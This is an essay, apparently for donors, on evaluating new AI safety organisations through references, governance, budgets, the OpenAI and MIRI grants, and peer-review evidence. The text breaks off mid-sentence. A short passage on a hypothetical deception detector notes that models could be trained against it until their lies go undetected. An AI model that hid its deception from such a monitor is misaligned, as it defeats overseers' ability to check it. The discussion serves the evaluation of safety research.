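Wang and colleagues checked whether the near-miss group did better only because its weaker scientists had dropped out. They removed narrow winners with poor hit rates until both groups had lost the same share of people, and the near-miss group still did better. They concluded that failure itself may have improved those who stayed. I doubt the check is strong enough to support that conclusion. If rejected scientists came back mainly when their recent papers had done well, and funded ones came back regardless, trimming the funded group would not make the two comparable. The safest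 lesson is that a narrow rejection years ago should not count for or against a founder. The study offers a donor little evidence about people whose applications failed by a wide margin.

These results apply best to an established researcher who wants to continue similar work with a few colleagues. Freedom and several years of patience plausibly help there for the same reasons as in biology. The results apply poorly to a founder who plans to hire fifty people, because most of the scientists studied worked in universities or hospitals that already had payroll, buildings, students and staff to deal with auditors. All three studies measure individuals, so a donor can't use them to estimate how often brilliant scientists are bad at running an institute. Citations are also a poorer measure in AI safety, where few people work on some of the problems and an organisation may withhold a finding because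 it could be misused.

### References and recruits

Founders offer references from people who like them. A referee is more useful if they have nothing to gain from the answer, which means no joint project with the founder, no hope of a job and no money from the organisation. A former manager is good, but someone who used to report to the founder is often better, because they know how the founder treats people who have no power to promote the founder.

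A donor will learn more by asking referees specific questions than by asking for their opinion of the founder. The donor can ask what the founder got badly wrong and what happened next, or whether the referee would work for the founder again. A good reference sounds like a description of a particular person and includes specific events, at least one of them unflattering, whereas a string of superlatives is nearly worthless. A referee who agrees to talk but becomes vague about the founder's management probably has reservations, and it is worth ringing two more people.

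In AI safety it can be hard to find a referee without a stake. The field is small, many of its organisations depend on the same funder, and people who might criticise a founder may have to deal with them soon afterwards. Critics can have a stake too, since rival groups compete for the same money and staff. The donor should therefore ask each referee how they know the founder and who pays them, and should look for at least one person outside the circle who has worked closely enough with the founder to have an informed opinion.

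Researchers' agreement to join is stronger evidence than a favourable opinion, because they are giving up a salary and perhaps shares in an AI company. The strongest evidence of this kind is two or three researchers who could work almost anywhere, have already resigned from their jobs, and can explain what they will do in their first six months. A list of distinguished advisers is weak evidence, because many advisers have agreed only to one phone call a year.

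A recruit's promise to join if the organisation gets funded is moderate evidence of its quality, and a donor can test it by talking to the recruit. It also helps to ask who turned the founder down. Every founder who has recruited seriously has had some refusals, and those people studied the organisation with their own careers at stake. Recruits can mislead a donor when they all come from the same team. They know one another's strengths and can start quickly, but they share habits and blind spots, and most of them may have joined because one of them did. High pay also makes a decision to join weaker evidence.

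### Who runs operations

A research organisation needs someone to pay the staff, sign the lease, keep the accounts and notice when a computing bill is ten times what it should be. In a new organisation, that is often the founder. The donor should ask who does this work. The right person has done it before, can produce last month's accounts within a day or two, and does not have sole power to move large sums. Planning to hire someone once the grant arrives is reasonable for two people asking for $200,000, but it is a poor answer from an organisation asking for $10 million. A very small group can also use a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives the money and keeps the books for it.

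Bad administration can ruin good research. Administration also gives a donor some evidence about how people handle an ordinary task that outsiders can check. But good administration does not make research good, and a donor who understands accounts better than mathematics may give it too much weight.

Karnofsky's 2012 criticism of the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI, used only public information and relied heavily on evidence of this sort. The forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute critique* reproduces the part of it about the organisation. Because the institute was not repeating something that had worked before, he thought he had to put a lot of weight on the general competence of its people.

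One of his complaints was that the institute lacked impressive endorsements. Supporters had pointed him to the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but he had found no statement from either agreeing with the institute's views on AI. He thought, from watching them speak, that they disagreed with those views. They might have been supporting its annual conference, or ambitious technology in general. A donor who sees a famous name on a website can ask what exactly that person endorses.

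Karnofsky also thought the institute had passed up chances to test itself. Its goals were either basic, such as a new website, or vague, such as publishing more papers. The institute hoped to work out how to make advanced AI safe before anyone else built it, so he wanted to see some objectively impressive achievement along the way, perhaps a harmless invention that people would pay for. Meanwhile, its core staff seemed to spend much of their time on blog posts and rationality training, and Yudkowsky was planning popular books.

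Karnofsky therefore objected to the confidence of the institute's staff and supporters, who often implied that they reasoned better than other people. Their main evidence was the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on how to think. Karnofsky had read and enjoyed most of them, but he compared them to essays on what makes a good basketball player, which do not show that the writer can play. He feared that people who believed they reasoned better than others would blame every rejection on their critics' poor thinking and hire only those who already agreed with them.

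In 2009 someone stole $118,803 from the institute, equal to 22% of its $541,080 budget for that year. A theft that large pointed to a serious failure of hiring or financial control, and Karnofsky had found no satisfactory public account of it.

Some of his tests suit a company better than a research institute. He listed wealth, power and commercial success among the best evidence of good reasoning, and many excellent mathematicians would fail that test. His broader complaint is still valid, because the institute had not chosen his tests or any others that an outsider could follow.

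Muehlhauser, who had become executive director only months earlier, accepted most of the criticism. He said the objections were either correct, especially those about past competence, or ones the institute had never answered clearly in writing. He had no management experience. By his own account, he solved most problems by reading expert advice, asking people who had solved them before and doing what they said. When he called the institute's advisers, most told him nobody there had ever asked for their advice. The institute consolidated its bank accounts and had three or four people check them regularly. It built a donor database, wrote a strategic plan and began publishing monthly updates.

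Yudkowsky said he had known he couldn't run the organisation, and that donations had kept it going until it found someone who could. That is a reasonable argument for giving on trust. But Muehlhauser pointed out that many of the repairs cost very little and some came straight from a beginner's handbook for nonprofits. When an organisation leaves a problem alone for years even though it is cheap to fix, more money is unlikely to solve it. The donor should find out whether anyone there is willing to take responsibility for fixing it.

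Karnofsky (2016) announced a reversal in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, and the longer Open Philanthropy document explains it. In 2012 he had assumed that an important topic must have experts somewhere, and that their silence meant they had strong arguments against the institute. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in AI and found that most of their colleagues were uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious, but had no concrete reasons to dismiss it. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, with arguments close to the institute's, Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead it drew a lot of favourable attention, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that aligning AI with human values was a real problem. Karnofsky concluded that no existing field had the relevant expertise.

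A missing endorsement counts against an organisation only if qualified people have looked at its work. The donor can ask a few of them whether they have. It is strong evidence against the organisation if an expert has read the work and thinks its main argument fails, but almost no evidence if the expert has never heard of the organisation.

Karnofsky stood by part of his critique. He thought that MIRI had improved its operations and focus since 2012, which implies that they had needed improvement. He still thought that much of the effective altruism community, the movement of donors and researchers from which MIRI drew much of its support, gave too little weight to regular tests against reality. He also thought that people with very little time to investigate could reasonably keep to his older, stricter standard. His change of mind about the importance of AI risk is weak evidence about the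 quality of MIRI's research, since an organisation can be right about which problem matters and still make no progress on it.

### The board, the budget and personal ties

The Singularity Institute improved after it put someone new in charge. In an American nonprofit, that decision belongs to the board of directors, which appoints and dismisses the chief executive, approves the budget and can usually change the organisation's rules. A nonprofit has no shareholders to overrule the board, and its donors have no vote.

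Most members of a sound board are not the founder's employees, relatives or business partners, and at least one member reads the accounts properly. A board made up of the founder, the co-founder and an old friend can't be expected to remove the founder. The donor can ask for the bylaws, the minutes of the last few meetings and one example of a proposal the board rejected or changed. If the last request puzzles the founder, the board has probably not supervised them much. Donors can easily overrate formal independence, because outside directors may learn everything they know about the organisation from the founder. But a tiny board is normal for a group of three people in its first months, and the donor can accept a commitment to enlarge it by a set date.

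A donor can use the budget to check whether the founders have thought about the work. Suppose an organisation asks for $6 million a year to employ ten people. If salaries and benefits average $300,000, they come to $3 million, and the founders should be able to explain the other half, perhaps as $2 million for computing power and $1 million for premises, administration and a reserve. The donor can then ask what they would do with half the money. Founders with a plan can say which experiment they would cut first and which person they would not hire. If they simply halve every line, they probably chose the total first and then filled in the rest.

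The theft from the Singularity Institute is a reason for donors not to reward low spending on administration, though they often do. High salaries may also be justified when recruits could otherwise work for an AI company, but the donor should then ask whether they have competing offers.

A donor should ask for a written list of personal ties covering the founders, the directors, the person recommending the grant and any outside adviser. It should include marriages, shared homes, past employment, investments and jobs under discussion. Shares in an AI company matter particularly when the new organisation will criticise or evaluate that company. It is true that the field is small and everyone knows everyone, but that reply evades the question. A good answer lists the ties and says who stepped back from which decision.

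The people with the closest ties to an organisation may be biased, but they often know the most about it. In 2016 Karnofsky disclosed that he shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who was close to the community around MIRI. He thought his changing social circle had played a relatively minor part in changing his mind. He may have been right, but nobody is well placed to measure that influence on themselves. A donor can draw on what a founder's friend knows and still ask someone else to make the recommendation.

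### OpenAI in 2017

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy announced a grant of $30 million to OpenAI for general support, paid over three years at $10 million a year. OpenAI was then a nonprofit, little more than a year old. It had already published research and software, so the grant did not strictly come before results. The uncertainty was over who would control the organisation, and for what purpose, once its technology became valuable.

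The case for the grant depended on a partnership, and Open Philanthropy acknowledged in its write-up that the money itself was not the main point. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy was therefore paying for influence over a leading laboratory's behaviour, and the size of the grant makes sense only if one board seat was likely to provide some influence.

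The write-up also disclosed the personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. Few funders publish anything so frank. But the ties had left Open Philanthropy short of advice on OpenAI from equally knowledgeable people who did not work there, and disclosing them did not fix that. Donors considering following Open Philanthropy's lead could read the disclosure at the time and treat the grant as weaker independent evidence than its size suggested.

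In 2019 OpenAI set up a company under the nonprofit's control so that it could raise money from investors. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year. Karnofsky was on the board at the time, so he either lacked the power to stop the change or did not want to. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but had to take him back within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. In October 2025 the company became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint the company's directors.

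A donor in early 2017 could not have known most of this. OpenAI's leaders discussed a for-profit company later that year, in emails that the public saw only in 2024. In another of those emails, from January 2016, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, wrote that he expected OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI. Outsiders had only the founding announcement, which was much more favourable to sharing.

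Donors could have seen some of the warning signs at the time. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation barred it from operating for private gain, but committed it to open-sourcing its technology only "when applicable" and did not rule out a commercial subsidiary, which American charities may own. The founders had also announced $1 billion in pledges in December 2015, and a donor could have asked how much had arrived. OpenAI later put its total donations at about $130 million.

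A donor needs no inside information to ask what the founders will do if the research costs more than donors will give. A founder might answer that the organisation would stay small, merge with a better-funded one, or seek investors on certain conditions. The donor could then ask which of these answers the board is willing to put in writing. Without a written limit, the donor is relying on the future choices of a handful of directors, and on their ability to enforce those choices against staff and investors who might want something else.

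The personal ties also changed after the disclosure. Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei married, and in 2018 she joined OpenAI, so a director was married to one of the staff he helped oversee. She and her brother left at the end of 2020 and started Anthropic, a direct competitor, with several colleagues. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021. A list of conflicts needs updating at least once a year, and the donor has to ask for the update.

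## Judging the research plan with outside experts

A founder with an excellent record can still pick a problem that is too vague to solve, or one whose solution nobody would use. Most donors need a specialist to judge whether a method is likely to work, but they can ask the basic questions about a plan themselves, because an evasive answer is often easy to recognise without understanding the mathematics.

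### What to ask the founders

Suppose some founders want to build a lie detector for AI models. They hope to find signs in a model's internal activity that it is giving an answer it has the information to recognise as false.

The donor can begin by asking the organisation what would count as success. A strong answer describes a test that someone else could run, whereas "We will advance the understanding of deception in AI" is weak because almost any paper would qualify. An organisation building a deception detector, for example, could propose that an outside group train 20 models to hide a fact and 20 to answer honestly. The detector would pass if it flagged at least 18 of the models hiding the fact and no more than one of the honest models. A donor could see whether it had passed without understanding the method. Theoretical research rarely allows such a test, but theorists can list the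 properties a solution must have, explain why those properties matter, and show where existing methods fall short.

Founders often assume that AI companies will adopt their work because it makes AI safer, which leaves open who would use it and what they would have to give up. The donor should have more confidence in founders who have already asked the safety teams at two companies how they would run the detector before releasing a model, how much access they would give an outside group, and how long a delay they would accept. The donor can also list the steps between the research and its use, with a rough probability for each. If five things have to go right, and each has a 70% chance once the previous ones have, the research has about a 17% chance of being used. That may be good enough for a donor who accepts long odds, and the donor can use the list to choose which step to investigate next.

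When a donor asks what early finding would show that the approach is failing, the founders could say that they will drop the method unless, by the eighth month, their lie detector does better than simply asking the model whether it lied, on models that other people trained. A common reply is that research is unpredictable and negative results are useful too, which is true but would excuse any outcome. The founders should run the test before they hire people for the later stages, because a team that starts with the easy parts can spend most of the grant before it learns whether the hard part is possible.

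The donor also needs to know why nobody else is doing the work. Founders who say nobody else takes the problem seriously may not have looked hard. Other researchers may avoid a problem because they tried it and got stuck, because they think a solution would be useless, or because journals would not publish it, and only the last reason is encouraging. Better founders can name their nearest competitors: "A university group tried this two years ago but could study only small models. Two companies work on it, but they test only their own models. We have access to a large model from a third company." The donor can then call the university group and ask whether that is why it stopped.

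Safety research can also speed up dangerous capabilities, meaning AI abilities that could cause serious harm. Founders do not address this risk by saying that they run a safety organisation. They should be able to explain, for instance, that a developer could train a model against the lie detector until it no longer caught the model's lies. They should also say which results they would withhold, and who outside the organisation could delay a publication. It is a bad sign if they cannot think of any misuse, because a finding that gives developers more control over their systems will often help them in other ways too.

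A donor who hires specialists can borrow questions from Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers how hard it would be for someone else to get similar results, and wanted a concrete answer, such as a month of a graduate student's time. It asked its own advisers whether the obstacle the work addressed was real, how much the results would help if it was, and how the work was most likely to turn out to be relevant or irrelevant to safety. Asking about quality and relevance separately makes sense because excellent work can address a problem that will never arise. The review form has no question about dangerous capabilities, so a donor who copies it should add one.

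### How Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI

Karnofsky's criticism of 2012 had mostly concerned the institute's competence as an organisation. Four years later, Open Philanthropy tried to judge the mathematics.

Since 2013, MIRI had mostly worked on "Agent Foundations", its research agenda on how an ideal reasoner should think and make decisions. The work did not always fit into an academic field, so few people were clearly qualified to assess it. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI to choose five particularly noteworthy papers or results from the previous 18 months. At the funder's request, MIRI favoured work by newer staff, to show what an additional researcher might contribute. This also avoided older work that MIRI might have done with Paul Christiano, one of the funder's advisers.

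Four of the five items concerned "logical uncertainty". Someone who cannot calculate the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit of pi might reasonably give a one in ten chance that it is a 7, even though mathematics already fixes the answer. Ordinary probability theory allows only 0 or 1 for such a statement. MIRI wanted a theory of sensible probabilities for someone who has not finished the calculation. In one paper it looked for probabilities that respect the logical relations between statements, and in another for a way to learn from answers that arrive after very long delays. MIRI also submitted an unfinished draft and an unpublished result called logical induction. The fifth item, a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, dealt with software that has to check proofs about programs much like itself, for instance before it installs a new version of its own code.

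Four technical advisers took part: Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Each of the four written papers was read by two of them. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. It found only one outside reviewer for the paper on self-checking software, because so few people had the right background. No outsider reviewed logical induction, which MIRI had not written up and wanted to keep confidential at the time. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, reviewed it from a presentation.

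Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and how it might make AI safer. Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, spoke to MIRI about its management, staffing and budget. The staff and advisers then met for a whole day to compare their impressions.

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress. It also thought, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks of AI compared with other research it could fund. The reviewers mostly found the papers technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy got the impression from its advisers that an intelligent graduate student working without a supervisor might produce as much in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if AI transformed society within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural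 networks.

### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy published reviews of three of the papers. Both outside reviewers of the paper on delayed answers thought little of it, but for different reasons. The first found gaps in the proof of a lemma the main theorem depended on, and thought an expert would need a couple of weeks to reproduce the results and a month or two to write a correct argument. The second thought a competent graduate student could derive the results in a day or two. The first reviewer also listed nine earlier works on learning with delays and pointed out that some of them already allowed unlimited delays, while the second did not know of any.

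Open Philanthropy published three of the four reviews of this paper, and only one of those three reviewers identified the specific gaps. The other outside reviewer suspected that some arguments were not rigorous, and the adviser thought the technical quality was reasonable. A donor who had paid for only one review might have missed the problem. Someone who wants to know whether a proof is correct should ask a reviewer to check it line by line, since a specialist giving an overall opinion may not have done so.

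The paper on self-checking software did much better. Its outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, and called the results an important milestone. One adviser considered the paper about as promising as other safety research. The other admired it technically but rated it less promising than usual, mainly because they did not expect AI systems to reason by proving theorems. The most useful thing the donor learned was that the work was good but might not matter. Favourable and unfavourable reviews like these are compatible, and averaging them into one score would hide that finding.

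Christiano tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy noted that he had thought about related topics the longest and might understand the research better than the others. He had also collaborated with MIRI, so he may instead have shared its assumptions. A donor can't use the strength of his opinion to tell which explanation is right, but could ask him for an argument the other advisers had missed and see if it convinced them.

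### Why $500,000 followed

Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. After the review it recommended $500,000 for one year, about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget.

Open Philanthropy made the grant partly because its assessment of MIRI's research was uncertain, and traditional funders were unlikely to support such unusual work even if it proved valuable. It also considered that MIRI believed logical induction was better than its earlier results, and that some MIRI staff had started on a new agenda closer to ordinary machine learning. Finally, it expected the grant to bring more people and a wider variety of approaches to AI safety.

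Other reasons for the grant had little to do with the plan. MIRI had written in depth about the problem of giving AI systems the right values as early as 2001, and the advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that it deserved some support for this. Its senior staff had also spent a lot of time on the review, and Open Philanthropy wanted to compensate them. These may be good reasons to pay an organisation, but they are not evidence that its new research will succeed.

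The review helped reduce the grant to $500,000. Open Philanthropy admitted that it could have made a case for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It chose a sum to signal that it saw substantial value in MIRI but did not endorse it strongly enough to meet all its needs. A large foundation has to consider how other donors will interpret its grants, but a small donor has less reason to do so and should not treat the $500,000 as an estimate of what the research was worth.

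Besides stating its doubts about the research, Open Philanthropy said it thought MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem. It planned a deeper reassessment after two years. To renew the grant then, it would probably need a stronger and more easily evaluated case for the old agenda, impressive results from the new one, or some other new benefit.

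### MIRI's objections

MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and most of the criticism reasonable. Its executive director, Nate Soares, answered the reviewers point by point in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016). He agreed that neither of the two completed papers on logical uncertainty was very interesting alone. Each met one requirement for reasoning about unfinished calculations, but the simple methods they used did not work together. Attempts to reconcile them led to logical induction, which MIRI considered far more significant. Soares had counted the two papers as a single result among his top five. He had also suggested a game theory paper that he thought more likely to impress reviewers, but it was not among the five they assessed.

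Soares's replies to some objections corrected the reviewers. One reviewer wondered why the paper had not used a simple standard algorithm for the delayed answers. Soares replied that the paper contained an example designed to make that algorithm fail. Another reviewer suggested that a system might improve itself safely one component at a time, and Soares said MIRI had tried this and found it did not help. He accepted, however, that the proof with the gaps was "a bit lax", and a colleague published clarifications.

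MIRI drafted these comments after Open Philanthropy had made its decision. Before deciding, a donor should give the founders a few days to answer the reviews in writing, then ask the reviewers which answers they accept. This takes little time and shows the donor whether the founders can tell a reviewer's misunderstanding from a real mistake in their plan.

Soares suspected that the deeper disagreement was over how hard it is to make very capable AI safe without a theory of how it reasons. He was more pessimistic about this than the advisers, and more hopeful that basic research could change what kind of AI people build first. A referee who checks theorems cannot settle either question. Yudkowsky had argued before the review that the techniques that eventually make AI safe would probably be very simple at their core, so a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem would think them obvious.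 On that view, reviewers who reward difficulty would reward the wrong research. He may be right, but researchers with obvious and useless ideas could make the same argument. If other researchers began to use the ideas, that would be better evidence of their value.

MIRI had also predicted that reviewers would probably not be impressed without much longer conversations, whether or not it had made substantial progress. In an email before the reviews, Soares gave the paper on logical relations a 20% chance of a good reception from outsiders, the one on delays 8% and the one on self-checking software 10%. He was roughly right about the first two papers, though he had not expected anyone to find serious technical flaws. The paper on self-checking software did much better than he expected.

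If good and bad work get the same reviews, the reviews are not evidence of quality. Suppose a reviewer would be unimpressed by valuable research 80% of the time and by worthless research 95% of the time. A donor who thinks the research is 50% likely to be valuable should lower that estimate only to 46% after one unimpressed review. Eight independent unimpressed reviews would lower it to 20%, but reviewers with the same gaps in their background are not independent, so the estimate should stay higher than that. With these invented numbers, an enthusiastic review is much more informative, because it would raise the estimate from 50% to 80%.

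### The larger grants of 2017 and 2019

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to MIRI of $3.75 million over three years, which raised its annual support to two and a half times the previous amount and was meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget. It had received a very positive review of logical induction from a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and generally regarded as outstanding in the field. It had not previously found anyone comparable who was as excited about MIRI's research. Its advisers' views still left it sceptical on balance, but it now saw a much more robust case that the research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable. It had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an outsized endorsement of MIRI.

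How much weight this review deserved depends on how many people Open Philanthropy asked. If 20 researchers each have a 5% chance of liking worthless work, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. The announcement does not name the reviewer or give their arguments, so another donor could not check the evidence that changed the funder's mind. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it would not generally make a comparable grant based on such a review alone. The review mattered because Open Philanthropy had other reasons for supporting MIRI, such as the institute's thoughtfulness and shared values. A donor who did not already accept those reasons had much less reason to fund MIRI too.

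In 2019 Open Philanthropy added $2,652,500 over two years. It saw the basic arguments for and against much as before, but this time a committee set the amount. According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, staff and trusted outside advisers read material from several organisations, discussed them, and voted on how to divide a fixed budget, with the option of saving some of it. Open Philanthropy averaged the votes. It discontinued the committee in February 2022.

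Averaging votes limits the influence of any one enthusiast or sceptic, but it makes the result harder to learn from because an average doesn't include the voters' reasons. Although the 2016 account was hesitant, MIRI could learn from it what might earn a renewal. A committee can keep this advantage if each member writes down what would change their vote. Such notes would have been useful here because MIRI later became much more pessimistic about its own research.

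The three grants came to about $6.9 million. The most thorough public explanation accompanied the smallest of them.

### How well reviewers predict success

It is hard to tell from one case whether the reviewers were any good. The NIH offers much more data, because it scores applications and researchers can count what the funded ones produced. In *Big names or big ideas*, Li and Agha (2015) followed more than 130,000 grants that the NIH awarded between 1980 and 2008. Among these funded grants, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 19% fewer high-impact publications. The pattern held after they controlled for applicants' earlier publications, grants and institutions, so the reviewers had apparently noticed something about the proposals that the applicants' CVs did not show.

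Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed data on 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20% and found that, within that group, the scores predicted productivity poorly. *Research Funding*, an essay that draws on the reanalysis, describes the predictions as scarcely better than chance and the differences in typical output as trivial. It adds that two earlier studies, one of more than 400 NIH applications and one of 1,492, also found that reviewers predicted poorly.

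Both results can be true because Li and Agha's data also included tens of thousands of grants with worse scores, and it is easier to tell good proposals from mediocre ones than from very good ones. A weak tendency can also be clear across 130,000 grants but of little help to a donor with two proposals. Neither analysis could show how many good ideas the reviewers had rejected, because the NIH did not fund those applications.

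Reviewers are unlikely to rank proposals accurately if they disagree with one another. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier and colleagues (2018) recreated the NIH review process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. On average, two scores for the same application were no more alike than two scores for different applications. The NIH had eventually funded all 25, so the reviewers were again trying to separate fairly strong proposals.

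Elsewhere, reviewers have agreed somewhat more. The intraclass correlation, a common measure of agreement, is 1 when reviewers agree completely and about 0 when their scores for the same application are no more alike than chance would produce. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites figures of 0.18 to 0.37 at the US National Science Foundation and 0.38 to 0.55 at the Austrian Science Fund. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of a European Union research programme, found high agreement even before the experts met to discuss their scores. Reviewers can therefore agree well, but their agreement does not show that they were right about which projects would succeed.

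A donor can make scores more consistent by hiring more reviewers. If two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.3, the averages of two separate panels of three would correlate at about 0.56, and those of two panels of eight at about 0.77. Averaging reduces the effect of each reviewer's quirks, but not of a mistake they all share, such as unfamiliarity with MIRI's reasons for choosing its problems.

It seems harder to improve agreement by choosing a particular kind of reviewer. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. It examined factors such as reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another, and found mostly small effects. Some disagreement is also useful because, as *Registered report protocol* points out, no reviewer knows a whole field and different experts bring different knowledge. The donor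 should read the reasons for a disagreement before treating it as noise.

Reviewers seem to agree more about weak proposals. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application was good enough to fund 81–82% of the time for the poorer applications, but only 33–35% of the time for the top-scoring ones. Reviewers with more expertise did no better. Part of the gap between poorer and top-scoring applications could arise by chance. If two reviewers each picked a fifth of the applications at random, the second would agree with 80% of the first one's rejections but only 20% of the first one's choices. The figures are therefore weaker evidence than they appear that reviewers can recognise a bad plan. A specific flaw is more convincing because other people can check it, as MIRI did with the gaps in its proof.

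### Predictions about AI research

The results of AI research can be hard for experts to predict, even though many AI experiments take weeks, whereas biomedical grants pay for years of laboratory work. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked experts which of two research ideas would score higher on standard tests. The ideas came from conference papers, so the team already knew the answers. In natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, the experts were right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. An AI system that the team had trained on 6,000 other pairs got 64.4% of the same comparisons right, and 77% of a larger set.

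The experts again had a difficult sample, since both ideas had usually been good enough to publish, so this result may understate the value of expert review. A donor also wants to know whether the work will make AI safer, which a score on a standard test may not show. The AI system has the same limitation, and its accuracy on unpublished ideas was only 63.6%. OpenAI's o3, a leading general model at the time, did no better than chance without the special training. Newer models may do better, but a donor should test one on past projects with known outcomes before relying on its assessment of a new plan.

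Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, tested how experts' ratings of research ideas change once the ideas have been carried out. They randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out ideas written by either an expert or an AI model. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from. In an earlier study, experts had rated the AI-written ideas as more novel. After the projects were done, the AI-written ideas' scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality fell significantly more than those of the human ideas, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

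Reviewers of a written plan may be responding partly to how well it reads, and founders can now produce a fluent plan in an afternoon. A donor may learn more from a hundred hours of work on the riskiest step, with a specialist reading the result, than from several more opinions about the plan.

Reviewers are most useful when a donor asks them to look for errors, missed earlier work and steps that cannot succeed. The donor can reject a plan if reviewers find a serious flaw that its founders cannot answer. A slightly higher average score is a poor reason to choose between sound plans, because the evidence suggests that reviewers cannot reliably rank strong proposals. *Research Funding* argues for a modified lottery, in which reviewers remove the weak proposals and the rest are chosen at random. A donor with two sound plans can usually choose on other grounds, such as the quality of the people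 and whether someone else is likely to fund the work. If those don't settle it, the donor can toss a coin, which is cheaper than commissioning more reviews.

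## Deciding how much to give and on what terms

Reviewers can help a donor reject a weak plan, but they rarely say how much money to give a sound one. The amount founders request is also an unreliable guide, because many ask for what they think the funder will pay. Coefficient Giving encourages many of its grantees to ask for more, as it did with Sampura, and suggests bigger budgets for computing power and competitive salaries. Most of its grants above $20 million for reducing global catastrophic risks date from 2026.

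A donor can ask what each further sum would buy. Suppose a new organisation wants $10 million. The first $2 million might pay a few researchers to test the central idea, and the next $3 million might let them try it on several kinds of AI model. The last $5 million might pay for large experiments that make sense only if the idea works. The donor has good reason to pay for the test now, but can't know until it is done whether the large experiments would be worth running.

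Lightcone Commons is a funding platform that Oliver Habryka launched in 2026. As Zvi explains in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, each participant draws a curve for every organisation, showing how much they value additional money at each level of funding. Participants then take turns giving to whichever remaining opportunity they value most. Habryka warns that it is often very hard to tell how much more money an organisation could use well, and he thinks many of the most effective grants are small. A donor working alone can draw the same curve, preferably before hearing how much the founders hope to raise.

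### All at once or in stages

The best argument for a large grant is that few good researchers will leave a well-paid job or a permanent post for one year of funding. A donor who offers a small first grant may therefore test a weaker team than the one in the proposal, and learn little about what the better team would have done.

Computing power is expensive too, and some questions about large models can't be answered on small ones. Organisations also need time to hire and plan, which is why Coefficient Giving considers money today worth more than money in two years. It makes a similar argument in global health, where the case doesn't depend on how soon powerful AI arrives. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, explains that the funder is spending faster partly to create opportunities that later donors can expand. If the research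 is needed within two or three years, a cautious first year uses up much of that time.

Staged funding means giving a small sum first and deciding on the rest after seeing what it produced. This makes sense because four people can sometimes find out in six months that an approach won't work. If the organisation has grown to forty people before it finds this out, the discovery costs much more, and most of the staff have a personal reason to dispute it.

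An organisation can also grow faster than it finds good ideas. A founder who hires thirty researchers in six months needs worthwhile projects for all of them, but may spend the year interviewing and managing instead of working out which projects are worthwhile. Some researchers then end up on weaker projects and want to continue them.

Other donors may also misread a large grant. Some will treat it as an endorsement and give without checking, while others will assume the organisation has all it needs. Open Philanthropy considered this when it limited its 2016 grant to MIRI to $500,000. Recruits may also misread a small first grant as a lack of confidence. The donor can reduce both problems by publishing the reasons for the sum, including the estimated chance that the project will fail.

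### A worked example

In this invented example, an organisation needs $100 million to carry out a plan that has a 10% chance of success. Success would be worth $2,000 million, and failure would be worth nothing. If the donor gives the whole sum at once, the expected value is $200 million and the expected net gain is $100 million.

The donor could instead pay $20 million for a pilot, and the other $80 million only if the pilot gives a good signal. The pilot gives a good signal for 80% of plans that would succeed and 20% of plans that would fail. The chance of a good signal is therefore 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26, and the expected cost is 20 + 0.26 × 80 = $40.8 million.

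There is an 8% chance that the plan passes the pilot and would succeed, which is worth $160 million if the delay does no harm. If a share *d* of that value survives the delay, the net gain from staging is $(160*d* − 40.8) million. This exceeds $100 million only if *d* is above 0.88, so the donor should stage the grant only if the delay would destroy less than 12% of the value.

The result changes a lot with the chance of success:

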